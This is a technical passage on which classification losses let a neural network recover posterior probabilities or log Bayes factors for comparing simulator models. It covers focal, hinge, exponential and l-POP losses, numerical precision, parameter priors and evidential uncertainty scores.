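### What makes a loss "reasonable"

Saerens and colleagues require the following of a loss:

- It is zero when the output equals the label and positive otherwise.
- It grows as the output moves away from the label in either direction.
- It is twice continuously differentiable in the output, which makes its slope zero where output and label agree.
- It depends on the data only through the output.

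These conditions are stricter than the formula needs. Cross-entropy does not meet them, because its slope for label 1 is −1 at an output of 1. The formula still works for cross-entropy and returns f unchanged, as it does for every differentiable loss whose minimiser is p.

Saerens and colleagues add one more condition, which is that the conversion must be strictly increasing. Write g(f) for the converted output B′(f)/(B′(f) − A′(f)). A little algebra puts the slope of the conditional expected loss in the form

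(B′(f) − A′(f)) × (g(f) − p).

For a reasonable loss the first factor is positive, so the slope has the same sign as g(f) − p. If g rises steadily from 0 to 1, the conditional expected loss falls until g(f) = p and then rises, so it has one minimum. If g decreases anywhere, the conditional expected loss has several stationary points for some values of p.

One of the paper's example losses is 1 − exp(−(f − m)²), whose conversion rises steadily. Narrowing the well around the correct label breaks this steady rise. The loss 1 − exp(−4(f − m)²) meets all four listed conditions, but at p = 1/2 it has two equally good outputs, 0.02 and 0.98, and the stationary point at 1/2 is a maximum. The conversion is still correct at both minima because it relies only on the stationarity condition. In practice, though, the best output jumps from 0.02 to 0.98 as p rises through 1/2. A network that computes a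 continuous function has to cross that gap, and converted outputs from inside it are wrong.

The theory is less complete for more than two models. The stationarity conditions are linear in the posterior probabilities, so for n models whose outputs sum to one, Saerens and colleagues solve n − 1 linear equations to find those probabilities. They could not give general conditions under which a solution exists and corresponds to a minimum, so they recommend checking each loss individually. They checked two losses numerically with three outputs, and the probabilities they solved for matched the true ones.

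They also note that the two-model formula applies to each output separately if the loss is a sum of terms that each involve one output. This holds only if the outputs can vary independently. For example, with three equally probable models and the sum of cubed errors as the loss, independent outputs settle at 0.41, which the formula converts to the correct probability of 1/3, as with the physician. A softmax layer forces the outputs to sum to one, so they settle at 1/3, which the formula converts to 0.2.

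### Losses that discard the probability

The title of Saerens and colleagues' paper makes a broad claim, but it covers only "reasonable" losses, and three of the best-known losses in classification do not qualify.

Absolute loss, |f − m|, is the linear rule and also the polynomial loss with α = 1. It violates the condition that the slope be zero at the correct label. Putting A′ = −1 and B′ = 1 into the formula gives 1/2 for every output, so it does not recover p. No other function of the output would recover p either, because the best output is 1 whether p is 0.51 or 0.99.

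Hinge loss, the standard loss for support vector machines, has the same defect on a different scale. The output v can be any real number, and the loss is max(0, 1 − v) for M1 and max(0, 1 + v) for M0. Between −1 and 1 the conditional expected loss is 1 + (1 − 2p)v, a straight line in v. Its minimum is at v = 1 if M1 is more probable and at v = −1 if M0 is, so eight, nine and ten heads all produce an output of 1.

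Reid and Williamson examine hinge loss through a family of smooth losses, ln(1 + e^(c(1−v)))/c, that approach it. (Their text has the parameter, here c, tending to zero, but the family approaches hinge loss as c grows.) Each smooth loss has a valid conversion from score to probability, so the ability to recover the probability is lost gradually as c grows.

| Heads in ten tosses | p | Best output, c = 10 | Best output, c = 100 | Best output, hinge loss |
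|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.007 | 1.0007 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1.212 | 1.021 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.989 | 1.452 | 1.045 | 1 |

With c = 100, the three cases are still distinct in principle, but a network's output would have to be accurate to two decimal places to distinguish them.

Practitioners often get probabilities from a support vector machine by Platt scaling, which fits a sigmoid to the outputs using labelled data. At the exact minimum of the hinge loss, Platt scaling could at best return the average share of M1 among all sequences with output 1, which is 0.83 for eight heads and ten heads alike. Real support vector machines do not reach the pointwise minimum, and their outputs vary, so Platt scaling can extract some information from them. That information depends on how the outputs differ from the minimum, which the hinge loss does not guarantee.

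Zero-one loss, which is the error rate, has a slope of zero everywhere except at its jump at one half, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Its minimisers show only whether p is above one half, and a version with unequal costs shows only whether p is above some other threshold. Reid and Williamson prove that a loss is strictly proper exactly when, for every threshold between 0 and 1, it penalises predictions on the wrong side of that threshold.

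Whether a loss is proper therefore does not determine whether the probability p can be recovered from its minimiser. Zero-one loss is proper and absolute loss is not, but p cannot be recovered from the minimiser of either. The cubic loss is also improper, yet its minimiser determines p exactly. Recovery depends on whether different values of p always give different minimisers.

### Focal loss

Focal loss is a widely used modern loss that needs converting. Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues proposed it in 2017 as an alternative to cross-entropy, and it has proved useful where one class greatly outnumbers the others. It multiplies the cross-entropy penalty by a power of the remaining error:

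A(f) = −(1 − f)^γ ln f

B(f) = −f^γ ln(1 − f).

Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the output for the correct class, so it equals cross-entropy when γ = 0. With γ = 2, the factor is 0.81 when p = 0.1 but only 0.01 when p = 0.9, so examples that the network already classifies well contribute almost nothing to the loss.

*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proved that the minimiser of focal loss always ranks the most probable class first, but that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0. With two classes, the best output is underconfident (closer to one half than p is) unless p is 0, 1/2 or 1, and the gap widens as γ increases. In the coin problem with γ = 2, the best output is 0.41 after five heads (the exact value is 0.27), 0.70 after nine (0.90) and 0.84 after ten (0.989).

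Charoenphakdee and colleagues show that the best output is underconfident whenever it gives the leading class more than one half, but with many classes it can be overconfident when all the outputs are small. They found overconfidence with as few as five classes, though only for γ of 0.03 or less.

The conversion follows from the slopes. Define

φ(v) = (1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) v ln v.

Then A′(f) = −φ(f)/f and B′(f) = φ(1 − f)/(1 − f), and the general formula gives

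p = [f/φ(f)] / [f/φ(f) + (1 − f)/φ(1 − f)].

For focal loss with several classes, Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that dividing each output f_i by φ(f_i) and rescaling the results to sum to one recovers all the posterior probabilities. The conversion has no parameters to fit and never changes which class ranks first. Temperature scaling, a common way of adjusting a network after training, divides all the raw outputs by one fitted number. This correction is exact for the polynomial loss with two models, with a temperature of 1/(α − 1). It is not exact for focal loss, because dividing the raw outputs by a constant can't undo that loss's distortion.

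On a problem with one real-valued input, three classes and known probabilities, a small network trained with cross-entropy recovered the true probabilities. Networks trained with focal loss at γ = 1 and γ = 5 made about as many classification errors as the cross-entropy network, but their outputs were too low where the true probabilities peaked. Temperature scaling brought the outputs closer to the true probabilities but left a large gap, while the conversion reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities almost to zero.

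The conversion had mixed results on photographs. Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained image classifiers of four sizes on two standard datasets, SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR10 (small pictures of objects), and measured the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The conversion greatly reduced the gap on SVHN but widened it for the largest network on CIFAR10. They attribute this to the way a large network trained on limited data learns to output values near 0 and 1 because its labels are 0 and 1. The underconfidence of focal loss happens to cancel this overconfidence, so converting the output leaves the network overconfident.

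The conversion helped less as the network grew and as the training data shrank, which supports that explanation. On CIFAR10, the best value of γ without conversion rose from 0 for the smallest network to 2 for the largest, and to 3 when the largest network had only a tenth of the data. On 30 further data sets, focal loss without conversion was usually less well calibrated than cross-entropy, and the conversion made the two roughly equal.

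An analyst comparing simulators can usually generate more training data, which removes the main cause of the overconfidence. The conversion should then behave more as it did on the synthetic problem than on CIFAR10. But the theorem covers only the exact minimiser, and the conversion can add error if the network does not reach it.

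## Losses that return the logarithm of the Bayes factor

The Bayes factor K may be 3 for one pair of models and 3 million for another, so scientists often compare the logarithms instead. Jeffrey and Wandelt recommend training a network to output ln K, or a simple function of it, rather than a probability that must then be converted to K.

Write h(x) for an output that can be any real number, and keep f for a probability between 0 and 1. The stationarity condition is the same as before, with h as the variable:

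p A′(h) + (1 − p) B′(h) = 0.

### The exponential and logistic losses

The exponential loss is V(h, m) = e^((1/2 − m)h), so A(h) = e^(−h/2) and B(h) = e^(h/2). The condition becomes

−(p/2) e^(−h/2) + ((1 − p)/2) e^(h/2) = 0

e^h = p/(1 − p)

h* = ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln K + ln(prior odds).

The last step uses the odds form of Bayes' theorem. The conditional expected loss is always positive, and its second derivative is a quarter of the loss itself, so this stationary point is the only minimum.

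The logistic loss is V(h, m) = ln(1 + e^((1 − 2m)h)). Its slopes are A′(h) = −1/(1 + e^h) and B′(h) = e^h/(1 + e^h). Multiplying the condition by 1 + e^h gives −p + (1 − p)e^h = 0, so the best output is again the log odds.

In the coin problem, with equal priors, the best output under either loss is −1.00 after five heads, 2.23 after nine and 4.53 after ten. An output of zero means the two models are equally probable. One addition corrects for unequal numbers of simulations. If the training set contains nine times as many sequences from the fair coin as from the other model, the best output after nine heads is 0.03, and adding ln 9 = 2.20 corrects it to 2.23.

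Jeffrey and Wandelt also raise 1 + e^((1 − 2m)h) to a power α. For positive α the best output is the log odds divided by 1 + α. At α = 1 this is the exponential loss plus a constant, and the best output is half the log odds. If we subtract 1 from the loss and divide by α, the result approaches the logistic loss as α shrinks towards zero.

### An ordinary classifier already contains the log odds

Substituting the sigmoid that usually ends a two-model classifier, f = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), into the two cross-entropy penalties gives

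−ln f = ln(1 + e^(−h))

−ln(1 − f) = ln(1 + e^h).

These are the two penalties of the logistic loss, so cross-entropy with a sigmoid is the same loss. The raw output of such a classifier, before the sigmoid, estimates the log odds, so an analyst can read them without retraining.

Computing K from the probability as f/(1 − f) gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but fails on a computer when K is large. Neural networks usually store numbers in 32 bits (single precision). Just below 1, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 2^(−24) apart, or about 0.00000006. The table shows the K we recover after storing the exact probability in this format.

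| Log odds | True K | K from the stored probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,026 | 22,016 |
| 14 | 1.20 million | 1.20 million |
| 15 | 3.27 million | 3.36 million |
| 16 | 8.89 million | 8.39 million |
| 17 | 24.2 million | 16.8 million |
| 18 | 65.7 million | infinite |

In single precision, once the log odds pass 17.3, 1 − p is less than half the gap between 1 and the next smaller number, so the stored probability is exactly 1. Computing the sigmoid directly from its formula gives 1 slightly earlier, at 16.6, because 1 + e^(−h) itself rounds to 1. In double precision the limit is about 37. Negative log odds of similar size don't have this problem, because computers store numbers near zero with much finer spacing than numbers near one. Single precision can hold the probability for a log odds of −18, or even −80.

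Some experiments need Bayes factors of this size. In *Conditional Neural Bayes Ratio Estimation for Experimental Design Optimisation*, Leeney, Gessey-Jones and colleagues (2026) study REACH, a radio experiment looking for a faint signal from hydrogen in the early universe. Emission from our own galaxy is 10,000 to 100,000 times brighter than the signal. They equate the physicists' "five sigma" standard with a K of about 1.7 million (a log of 14.4). In single precision, a K about 20 times larger would come out as infinite.

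They chose the exponential loss partly to avoid this problem. They also give the network the instrument's design along with the data, so one network estimates ln K for any design. To compare designs, they simulate data containing the signal and count how often the output exceeds a threshold. For a single night of observation, this detection probability varied by about 20 percentage points with the antenna's orientation.

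Rounding alone is a weak reason to abandon cross-entropy, since using the raw output h avoids it. Computing the training loss from h also prevents the infinite cross-entropy that occurs when a probability is stored as exactly 1 and the label is 0. Cross-entropy did worst at high K in Jeffrey and Wandelt's comparison of losses, but that comparison took the ratio of two estimated probabilities, so it does not separate the effect of the loss from the effect of taking the ratio.

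### Link functions

A link function is an invertible function that turns a network's raw output into a probability, most commonly the sigmoid. Many statisticians use the name for the inverse function, which turns a probability into a raw output. Reid and Williamson use the term "composite loss" for a proper loss applied to the output of a link. The logistic loss, for example, is cross-entropy applied to the output of a sigmoid.

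The exponential loss is one too. Its link follows from the conversion formula p = B′/(B′ − A′):

e^(h/2)/(e^(h/2) + e^(−h/2)) = 1/(1 + e^(−h)).

The correct link is again the sigmoid. Reid and Williamson show that a loss which depends only on the output times the sign of the label has a single correct link, unless the loss has flat stretches, so the scale of the output matters. Boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, traditionally uses the exponential loss without the factor of one half, e^(−v) for M1 and e^v for M0. The best output v is then half the log odds, and the correct link is 1/(1 + e^(−2v)). After nine heads, applying the ordinary sigmoid to v would give 0.75 instead of 0.90.

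To find the proper loss behind the exponential loss, write its penalties in terms of f. Since e^h = f/(1 − f),

A(f) = √((1 − f)/f) and B(f) = √(f/(1 − f)).

Dividing the slope of B by f gives the weight function:

w(f) = B′(f)/f = (1/2) [f(1 − f)]^(−3/2).

Dividing the slope of A by f − 1 gives the same result, so the loss is proper. *Transitions, Losses, and Re-parameterizations* (2018) gives half this weight for a version of the loss whose penalties are half as large.

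### How the exponential loss treats extreme probabilities

Cross-entropy has the weight 1/(f(1 − f)). The two weights are equal at f = 0.5, but at 0.99 the weight of the exponential loss is 5 times as large, and at 0.9999 it is 50 times as large. The regret has a simple form. If d is the error in the log odds, then

regret = √(p(1 − p)) × (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) − 2).

The expected exponential loss is the same for d and −d, so overstating K by a factor of ten raises it exactly as much as understating K by a factor of ten. Cross-entropy does not have this symmetry. The table adds the exponential loss to the earlier example with a true probability of 0.99.

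| Output f | Implied K | Regret under cross-entropy | Regret under exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.071 | 0.161 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| 0.99999 | 99,999 | 0.059 | 2.97 |

Under the exponential loss, exaggerating K a thousandfold costs 18 times as much as understating it elevenfold, whereas under cross-entropy it costs less.

A single confident mistake can produce a very large loss. If the network outputs a large Bayes factor K in favor of M1 but the data came from M0, the logistic loss is ln(1 + K) and the exponential loss is √K.

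| Reported K | Logistic penalty | Exponential penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 99 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1,000 |

The gradients differ even more. The slope of the logistic penalty with respect to h never exceeds 1 in size, while the slope of the exponential penalty is half the penalty itself, or 500 in the last row. Even a perfect network makes such mistakes, because among data sets with a true K of a million, about one in a million comes from M0. With the exponential penalty, one such data set in a training batch can outweigh thousands of ordinary examples.

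If one data set x appears many times in training, n1 times with label 1 and n0 times with label 0, both losses are lowest at h = ln(n1/n0), so the heavier weight does not extract more information from the labels. The losses differ when a network has to trade errors on some data sets against errors on others. The exponential loss then makes the network somewhat less accurate near even odds and more accurate at large Bayes factors.

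### The l-POP transform

Jeffrey and Wandelt's preferred loss goes a step further. They pass the network's output through a function J before applying the exponential loss:

V(h, m) = e^((1/2 − m)J(h)).

The earlier derivation applies with J(h) in place of h, so the best output satisfies J(h*) = ln K + ln(prior odds). Any strictly increasing function J that takes every real value would work.

Their starting point is the parity-odd power, h|h|^(α−1), which raises the size of h to the power α and keeps its sign. For α above 1 this function is nearly flat around zero, so a network whose outputs start near zero would learn slowly. Adding h gives the "leaky parity-odd power", or l-POP:

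J(h) = h + h|h|^(α−1).

The transform J(h) = h + h|h|^(α−1) has slope 1 + α|h|^(α−1), which is never less than 1. Jeffrey and Wandelt recommend α = 2, which gives J(h) = h + h|h|. They also tried the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially, and found it unreliable.

The transform does not change the underlying proper loss, so two networks that give the same ln K, one with the transform and one without, have the same loss. The transform does change how the loss depends on the raw output, and we can measure this change by the curvature of the conditional expected loss at its minimum. When the curvature is low, an error in the raw output raises the expected loss only slightly, and training corrects it slowly.

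| True K | Logistic | Exponential | Exponential with l-POP, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 99 | 0.0099 | 0.050 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0050 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0005 | 0.028 |

With l-POP, the curvature is 1 + 4|ln K| times that of the plain exponential loss. It still falls as K grows, but at K = 10^6 it is 56 times that of the plain exponential loss and about 28,000 times that of the logistic loss. The transform also narrows the range of raw outputs the network has to produce. At K = 10^6, the raw output is 3.25 instead of 13.8.

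The l-POP loss is not convex in the raw output, since for label 1 it bends downwards between 0 and 0.5. Reid and Williamson prove that for any proper loss and any differentiable link, the conditional expected loss has no false minima. They also warn that adding the losses of many data sets can destroy this property, though it preserves convexity. The lack of convexity matters less for neural networks, whose losses are not convex in the weights anyway.

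The formula that Jeffrey and Wandelt print for the inverse of J is wrong. They give

h* = sgn(y) |y|^(1/α),

where y is the log posterior odds and sgn(y) is its sign. This inverts the parity-odd power without the added h. For α = 2, solving h + h² = y for positive y and using symmetry for negative y gives the exact inverse:

h* = sgn(y) (√(1 + 4|y|) − 1)/2.

After ten heads, y is 4.53 and the best output is 1.69, while the printed formula gives 2.13. Someone using the printed formula would square the output to recover ln K and get a K of 17 instead of 93. In their instructions for using a trained network, Jeffrey and Wandelt correctly apply J itself to the output, which gives 1.69 + 1.69² = 4.53 to within rounding. Any correction for prior odds has to come after this step.

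The transform cannot stop the exponential from overflowing (exceeding the largest number the computer can store), although *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* presents it as a way to do so. The loss is the same function of the reported ln K with or without the transform, so in single precision the penalty for a wrong answer overflows in either case once the reported ln K exceeds about 177.

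### Losses that return the ratio itself

A network can also output the posterior odds, which equal K when the priors are equal. The maximum likelihood classifier loss, one of the four that Rizvi and colleagues compared, does this. Write r for a positive output. The loss is −ln r if M1 produced the data and r − 1 if M0 did, so the condition is

−p/r + (1 − p) = 0

r* = p/(1 − p).

Substituting r = e^h into the penalties −log r and r − 1 gives −h and e^h − 1, the loss that D'Agnolo and Wulzer proposed for particle searches. The two are the same loss on different scales, and both are unbounded from below. Rizvi and colleagues also used a square-root loss, with penalties 1/√r and √r, which becomes the exponential loss under the same substitution. They found that exponentiating the raw output worked much better than the common alternative of setting negative outputs to zero. Jeffrey and Wandelt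 generalise the square-root penalties to r^(−α/2) and r^(α/2). The best output is then the odds raised to the power 1/α. Their main text incorrectly gives the power as 1/(1 + α), but their summary table gives the correct value.

The maximum likelihood classifier loss treats the two models differently. When the classifier's output is converted to a probability f, the loss has weight function 1/(f(1 − f)²), which is about 100 times larger at f = 0.99 than at f = 0.01. The loss therefore penalises errors much more heavily when K is large than when K is small.

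Zellinger (2024), in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, characterises all the losses of this kind. With equal priors and in the present notation, one picks any strictly convex function φ and sets

A(r) = −φ′(r) and B(r) = r φ′(r) − φ(r).

The slope of the conditional expected loss is then proportional to φ″(r)(r − K), so the minimum is at r = K. Choosing φ(r) = r ln r − r gives the maximum likelihood classifier loss up to a constant. Choosing φ(r) = −2√r gives the square-root loss, and φ(r) = r²/2 gives a least-squares loss with penalties −r and r²/2.

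Zellinger mainly objects that traditional losses, including the logistic and boosting losses, favour accuracy at small ratios over accuracy at large ones. This is consistent with the finding that the exponential loss heavily penalises errors in large Bayes factors, because Zellinger measures the error in K itself. On that measure, mistaking 1,000 for 1,001 is as large an error as mistaking 1 for 2. Someone comparing models cares about the factor by which K is wrong, and on that scale the losses are easy to rank. The table gives each loss's penalty for a small percentage error in K, relative to how often M0 produces such data.

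| Loss | Formula | K = 1 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | K/(1 + K) | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Exponential | √K/2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Maximum likelihood classifier | K | 1 | 100 |
| Least squares on the ratio | K² | 1 | 10,000 |

Zellinger designed new losses that emphasize large ratios even more than the loss in the last row does. They are meant for tasks such as reweighting one sample to resemble another, where a few large ratios can dominate the result. They seem a poor fit for model comparison, because the maximum likelihood classifier loss already gives a penalty of almost a million to a network that outputs a K of a million for data from M0.

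### Several models in one network

With more than two models, cross-entropy with a softmax layer still gives log Bayes factors, because the differences between the raw outputs estimate the log posterior odds. Lehman, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ENFR*, give an exponential loss that does the same. The network has one output u_i for each of N models, after the l-POP transform. If model m produced the data, the loss is

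V(u, m) = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{j≠m} e^(−(u_m − u_j)/2).

Each term compares the correct model with one of the others. For two models, the loss reduces to the exponential loss with h = u_1 − u_0.

To find the minimum, hold x fixed and let p_i be the posterior probability of model i. Apart from the factor 1/(N − 1), the conditional expected loss is

Σ_i p_i Σ_{j≠i} e^(−(u_i − u_j)/2).

Adding the missing terms with j = i adds Σ_i p_i = 1, which does not depend on the outputs. The double sum then factors, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a lower bound:

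(Σ_i p_i e^(−u_i/2)) (Σ_j e^(u_j/2)) ≥ (Σ_i √p_i)².

Equality holds only if √p_i e^(−u_i/4) is the same multiple of e^(u_i/4) for every model. Taking logarithms, this means

u_i = ln p_i + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every model. The difference u_i − u_j is therefore the log posterior odds of model i against model j, and with equal priors it is the log Bayes factor. Lehman and colleagues prove the result for models simulated equally often. They assume that the densities are positive, the expected loss is finite, the network can represent the solution, and training reaches the global minimum.

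In the earlier example with three coins, the coin with a 0.9 chance of heads has the highest posterior probability, 0.79, after nine heads. The conditional expected loss is 1 when the three outputs are equal and 0.57 at its minimum. At the minimum, the output for the 0.9 coin exceeds the output for the coin of unknown bias by 1.45 and the output for the fair coin by 3.68.

The loss depends only on differences between the outputs, so it cannot determine c(x). This does not affect Bayes factors or posterior probabilities, but the outputs are not the log evidences themselves. Lehman and colleagues recover the evidences by adding a flow as one more "model". A flow is a generative network that can both produce samples and compute their probability density, and they train it on simulations from all the models together. The log evidence of model i is then the log Bayes factor of model i against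 the flow plus the log density of the flow.

### Several models, two at a time

The pairwise approach from the first section needs 28 classifiers for eight models. Each classifier estimates s_ij, the log Bayes factor of model i against model j. Siddharth Mishra-Sharma shows in *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* that scoring model k by its average log Bayes factor against the other N − 1 models makes the posterior too confident, even if every classifier is perfect.

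Let ℓ_k be the true log evidence of model k, so that s_kj = ℓ_k − ℓ_j. The average is

(1/(N − 1)) Σ_{j≠k} (ℓ_k − ℓ_j) = (N/(N − 1)) ℓ_k − (1/(N − 1)) Σ_j ℓ_j.

The last term is the same for every model, so every difference between two models grows by a factor of N/(N − 1). With two models, one scores s and the other scores −s, so the difference is twice the log Bayes factor. For the three coins after nine heads, averaging raises the probability of the 0.9 coin from 0.79 to 0.89. In Mishra-Sharma's example with eight models, the leading model rises from 0.52 to 0.58. More simulations would not help, because the error comes from the averaging rule.

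The remedy is to look for the log evidences that best fit all the pairwise results at once, by minimising

Σ_{i<j} (s_ij − (ℓ_i − ℓ_j))²

subject to the ℓ_k summing to zero. Setting the derivative with respect to ℓ_k to zero gives Nℓ_k = Σ_j s_kj, with s_kk = 0. The solution is therefore the sum of a model's results divided by N instead of N − 1, as if each model had also tied with itself. The ranking of the models stays the same and the exaggeration disappears.

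The fit also reveals when separately trained classifiers contradict each other, for example by favouring A over B, B over C and C over A. If each does so with a log Bayes factor of 1, the fitted evidences are all equal, and the sum of squared errors is 3 instead of 0. Simple averaging would give the same tie without revealing the contradiction. Mishra-Sharma suggests using the squared error as a diagnostic, although the method does not use it to widen the posterior's uncertainty.

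A single network with N outputs avoids this inconsistency because each log Bayes factor is a difference between two of its outputs. But adding a model to the comparison means retraining the network, while the pairwise approach needs only one new classifier for each existing model. The pairwise approach therefore suits Mishra-Sharma's application, in which a language model proposes new simulators in each round.

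## Which priors and which models the output depends on

A perfectly trained classifier returns the posterior probability under the distribution that produced its training pairs. The analyst sets that distribution by choosing the models, how often to simulate each one, the priors for their parameters and the part of the data that the network receives. Each choice changes the output, and only the effect of how often each model was simulated is easy to undo after training.

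### The prior over the models

The share of training pairs that come from M1 acts as its prior probability. Call this share q, and suppose an analyst wants a prior of π instead. If the output f estimates the probability itself, the corrected odds are

f/(1 − f) × (1 − q)/q × π/(1 − π).

The second factor removes the training prior and the third applies the new one. Suppose a network trained on equal shares of the two models outputs 0.90 for the coin of unknown bias after nine heads. A prior of 0.1 for that coin changes the output to 0.51, and a prior of 0.01 changes it to 0.09. For more than two models, we multiply each model's output by its new prior divided by its training share, then rescale the results to sum to one.

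The same factors can go into the loss instead, as the weights a1 and a0 from the variational argument. For a prior of 0.1 on M1, they are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for pairs from M1 and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for pairs from M0, and under squared loss or cross-entropy the best output after nine heads is again 0.51. Correcting the output is usually better, because one network then works for every prior. Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size, which by the standard formula is about 13,400 for 22,000 pairs with these weights. Simulating at the wanted prior can be worse still, because if the prior for M1 is 0.001, only about 22 of 22,000 pairs come from M1.

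### The priors over the parameters

The evidence is the likelihood averaged over the parameter prior, so putting more prior weight on values that fit the data poorly lowers it. In the table, the data are always nine heads, and the range of M1's uniform prior on the bias θ changes.

| Range of θ under M1 | Evidence of M1 | K | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.308 | 31.6 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.181 | 18.5 | 0.95 |
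| 0 to 1 | 0.091 | 9.3 | 0.90 |

Doubling the range from the second row to the third halves K, since almost none of the added values could plausibly produce nine heads.

A probability cannot range beyond 0 to 1, but many parameters have no natural limit, and then K can fall as far as the prior allows. Suppose a measurement x has a normal error with standard deviation 1. M0 puts the true value at zero, and M1 gives it a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ. Then

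K = (1 + τ²)^(−1/2) exp[x²τ² / (2(1 + τ²))].

For x = 3, which is highly significant in a conventional test, K falls from 18 with τ = 3 to 8.6 with τ = 10, 0.90 with τ = 100 and 0.09 with τ = 1,000. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. A very wide prior does little harm in parameter estimation, because the data soon outweigh it, but it can reverse the conclusion of a model comparison.

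Wide priors are common in practice. Lueber, Karchev and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Instantaneous Atmospheric Retrievals and Model Comparison with FASTER*, trained networks to compare 12 models of a planet's atmosphere, with 12 to 20 parameters each. In the models with clouds, the prior for the clouds' optical depth spans eight orders of magnitude. If a spectrum confined that depth to one order of magnitude, the evidence for a model with clouds would be about eight times lower than under a prior limited to that range.

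The network learns this penalty from the simulations. Radev and colleagues explain that a data set two models can both produce will appear more often among the simpler model's simulations, because the flexible model spreads its simulations more widely. They tested this with six models of human decision-making, each able to produce everything the simpler ones could. On data from a simpler model, the network on average assigned that model a higher probability than the more flexible ones.

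An analyst can correct a trained classifier's output for a new model prior, but cannot do the same for a new parameter prior, because that correction depends on the unknown evidence. Jeffrey and Wandelt suggest weighting each training pair by the ratio of the new prior to the old one at the parameter value that produced it, which requires keeping the parameter values. For the coin, a weight of 2 for θ above one half and 0 below it turns the third row of the table into the second. Weights can only narrow or reshape a prior, because they cannot supply simulations from parameter values that the old prior excluded.

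### When no model on the list is right

The outputs for the candidate models sum to one even if none of them produced the data. Suppose the candidates are a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias, with equal priors, and the data are 100 tosses in ten batches of ten, each with exactly five heads. A fair coin would produce this less than once in a million attempts, which is reason to suspect that the tosses are rigged. Yet the posterior probability of the fair coin is 0.89, because the batches are even less probable under the coin of unknown bias.

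Radev and colleagues use terms from the statistical literature to describe how the candidate models relate to the true process. A comparison is M-closed if the true process is one of the candidates, M-complete if a true process exists but may not be among them, and M-open if no true model is assumed to exist. The posterior probability can be read literally, as the probability that a model is the true one, only in the M-closed case. In the other two cases, it ranks the candidates but does not measure how well any of them fits.

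Radev and colleagues proposed an evidential network. For J models it returns J numbers α_1 to α_J, each at least 1, which define a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to one. Its mean gives the estimated posterior probabilities, α_i/Σ_j α_j. The sum Σ_j α_j measures the amount of evidence, and they use it to define an uncertainty score, u = J/Σ_j α_j. With three models, outputs of (5, 5, 5) and (1, 1, 1) both give each model a probability of one third, but u is 0.2 for the first and 1 for the second. They interpret the first output to mean that all three models explain the data well, and the second to mean that none does.

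Cross-entropy on the mean cannot produce this difference because that loss depends only on the ratios between the outputs, so they added a penalty, with weight λ, that pulls the outputs for the wrong models towards 1. They point out that the new loss is no longer strictly proper, and in their tests the probabilities became more underconfident as λ grew.

Radev and colleagues tested the score by adding a constant delay to simulated reaction times. Networks trained with the penalty output total uncertainty once the delay passed about four seconds, while a network trained without it output none at any delay. The score did less well in a second test, on three models of a nerve cell. Flipping the sign of the cell's voltage produces recordings that no real neuron could, yet the network assigned high confidence to one of the models. Radev and colleagues concluded that the score depends on which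 features the network has learned.

The variational argument shows that the score is unreliable because the best outputs depend on x only through the posterior probabilities. Two data sets with the same posterior probabilities therefore get the same outputs, even if one is typical of every model and the other is extremely rare under all of them. When three models are equally probable, the cross-entropy is lowest for any three equal outputs and the penalty is lowest when all are 1, so for every positive λ the minimum is at (1, 1, 1) rather than at, say, (5, 5, 5).

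In the coin problem with λ = 1, the best outputs after nine heads give M1 a probability of 0.83 instead of 0.90, with u = 0.35. After five heads, u is 0.75, even though that result is ordinary. Within the simulated range, u therefore mostly measures how evenly matched the models are. Any warning about strange data has to come from how the network extrapolates beyond that range.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, reached a similar conclusion about a wide class of evidential losses. Their theorem shows that, in the usual setting, training drives α_i towards 1 + νp_i, where the analyst fixes ν through the weight of the penalty. (The loss of Radev and colleagues has a slightly different form.) Uncertainty from a lack of knowledge should shrink as training data accumulate, but with this target it does not. In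 their image experiments it stayed almost constant as the training set grew, while accuracy rose. They regard the methods as useful for detecting unusual inputs but not for measuring uncertainty. They propose training several networks on random subsets of the data and teaching one network to reproduce the spread of their answers, which takes more computation.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues likewise argue that such scores are relative, not absolute, in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024). *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses an evidential loss to model clicks on ranked results, accepts the criticism and defends the method as a useful heuristic. For model comparison, that defence seems fair as long as nobody treats a low u as evidence that one of the models is right.

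### Compressed data

Analysts often reduce a large data set x to a few summary statistics s(x) before comparing models. A classifier trained on s(x) estimates p(M1|s(x)), which can be far from p(M1|x). Researchers learned this from approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), an older method that simulates from every model, keeps the simulations whose summaries lie close to the observed one, and counts how many come from each model.

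A statistic is sufficient for a model if, once we know it, the rest of the data contain no further information about that model's parameters. Robert, Cornuet and colleagues (2011), in *Lack of confidence in ABC model choice*, show that a statistic can be sufficient for both models and still lose information about which one is right. In that case,

K from the full data = [g1(x)/g0(x)] × K from the summary,

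where g1(x) and g0(x) are the probabilities of the full data given the summary under each model. More computing does not remove the first factor.

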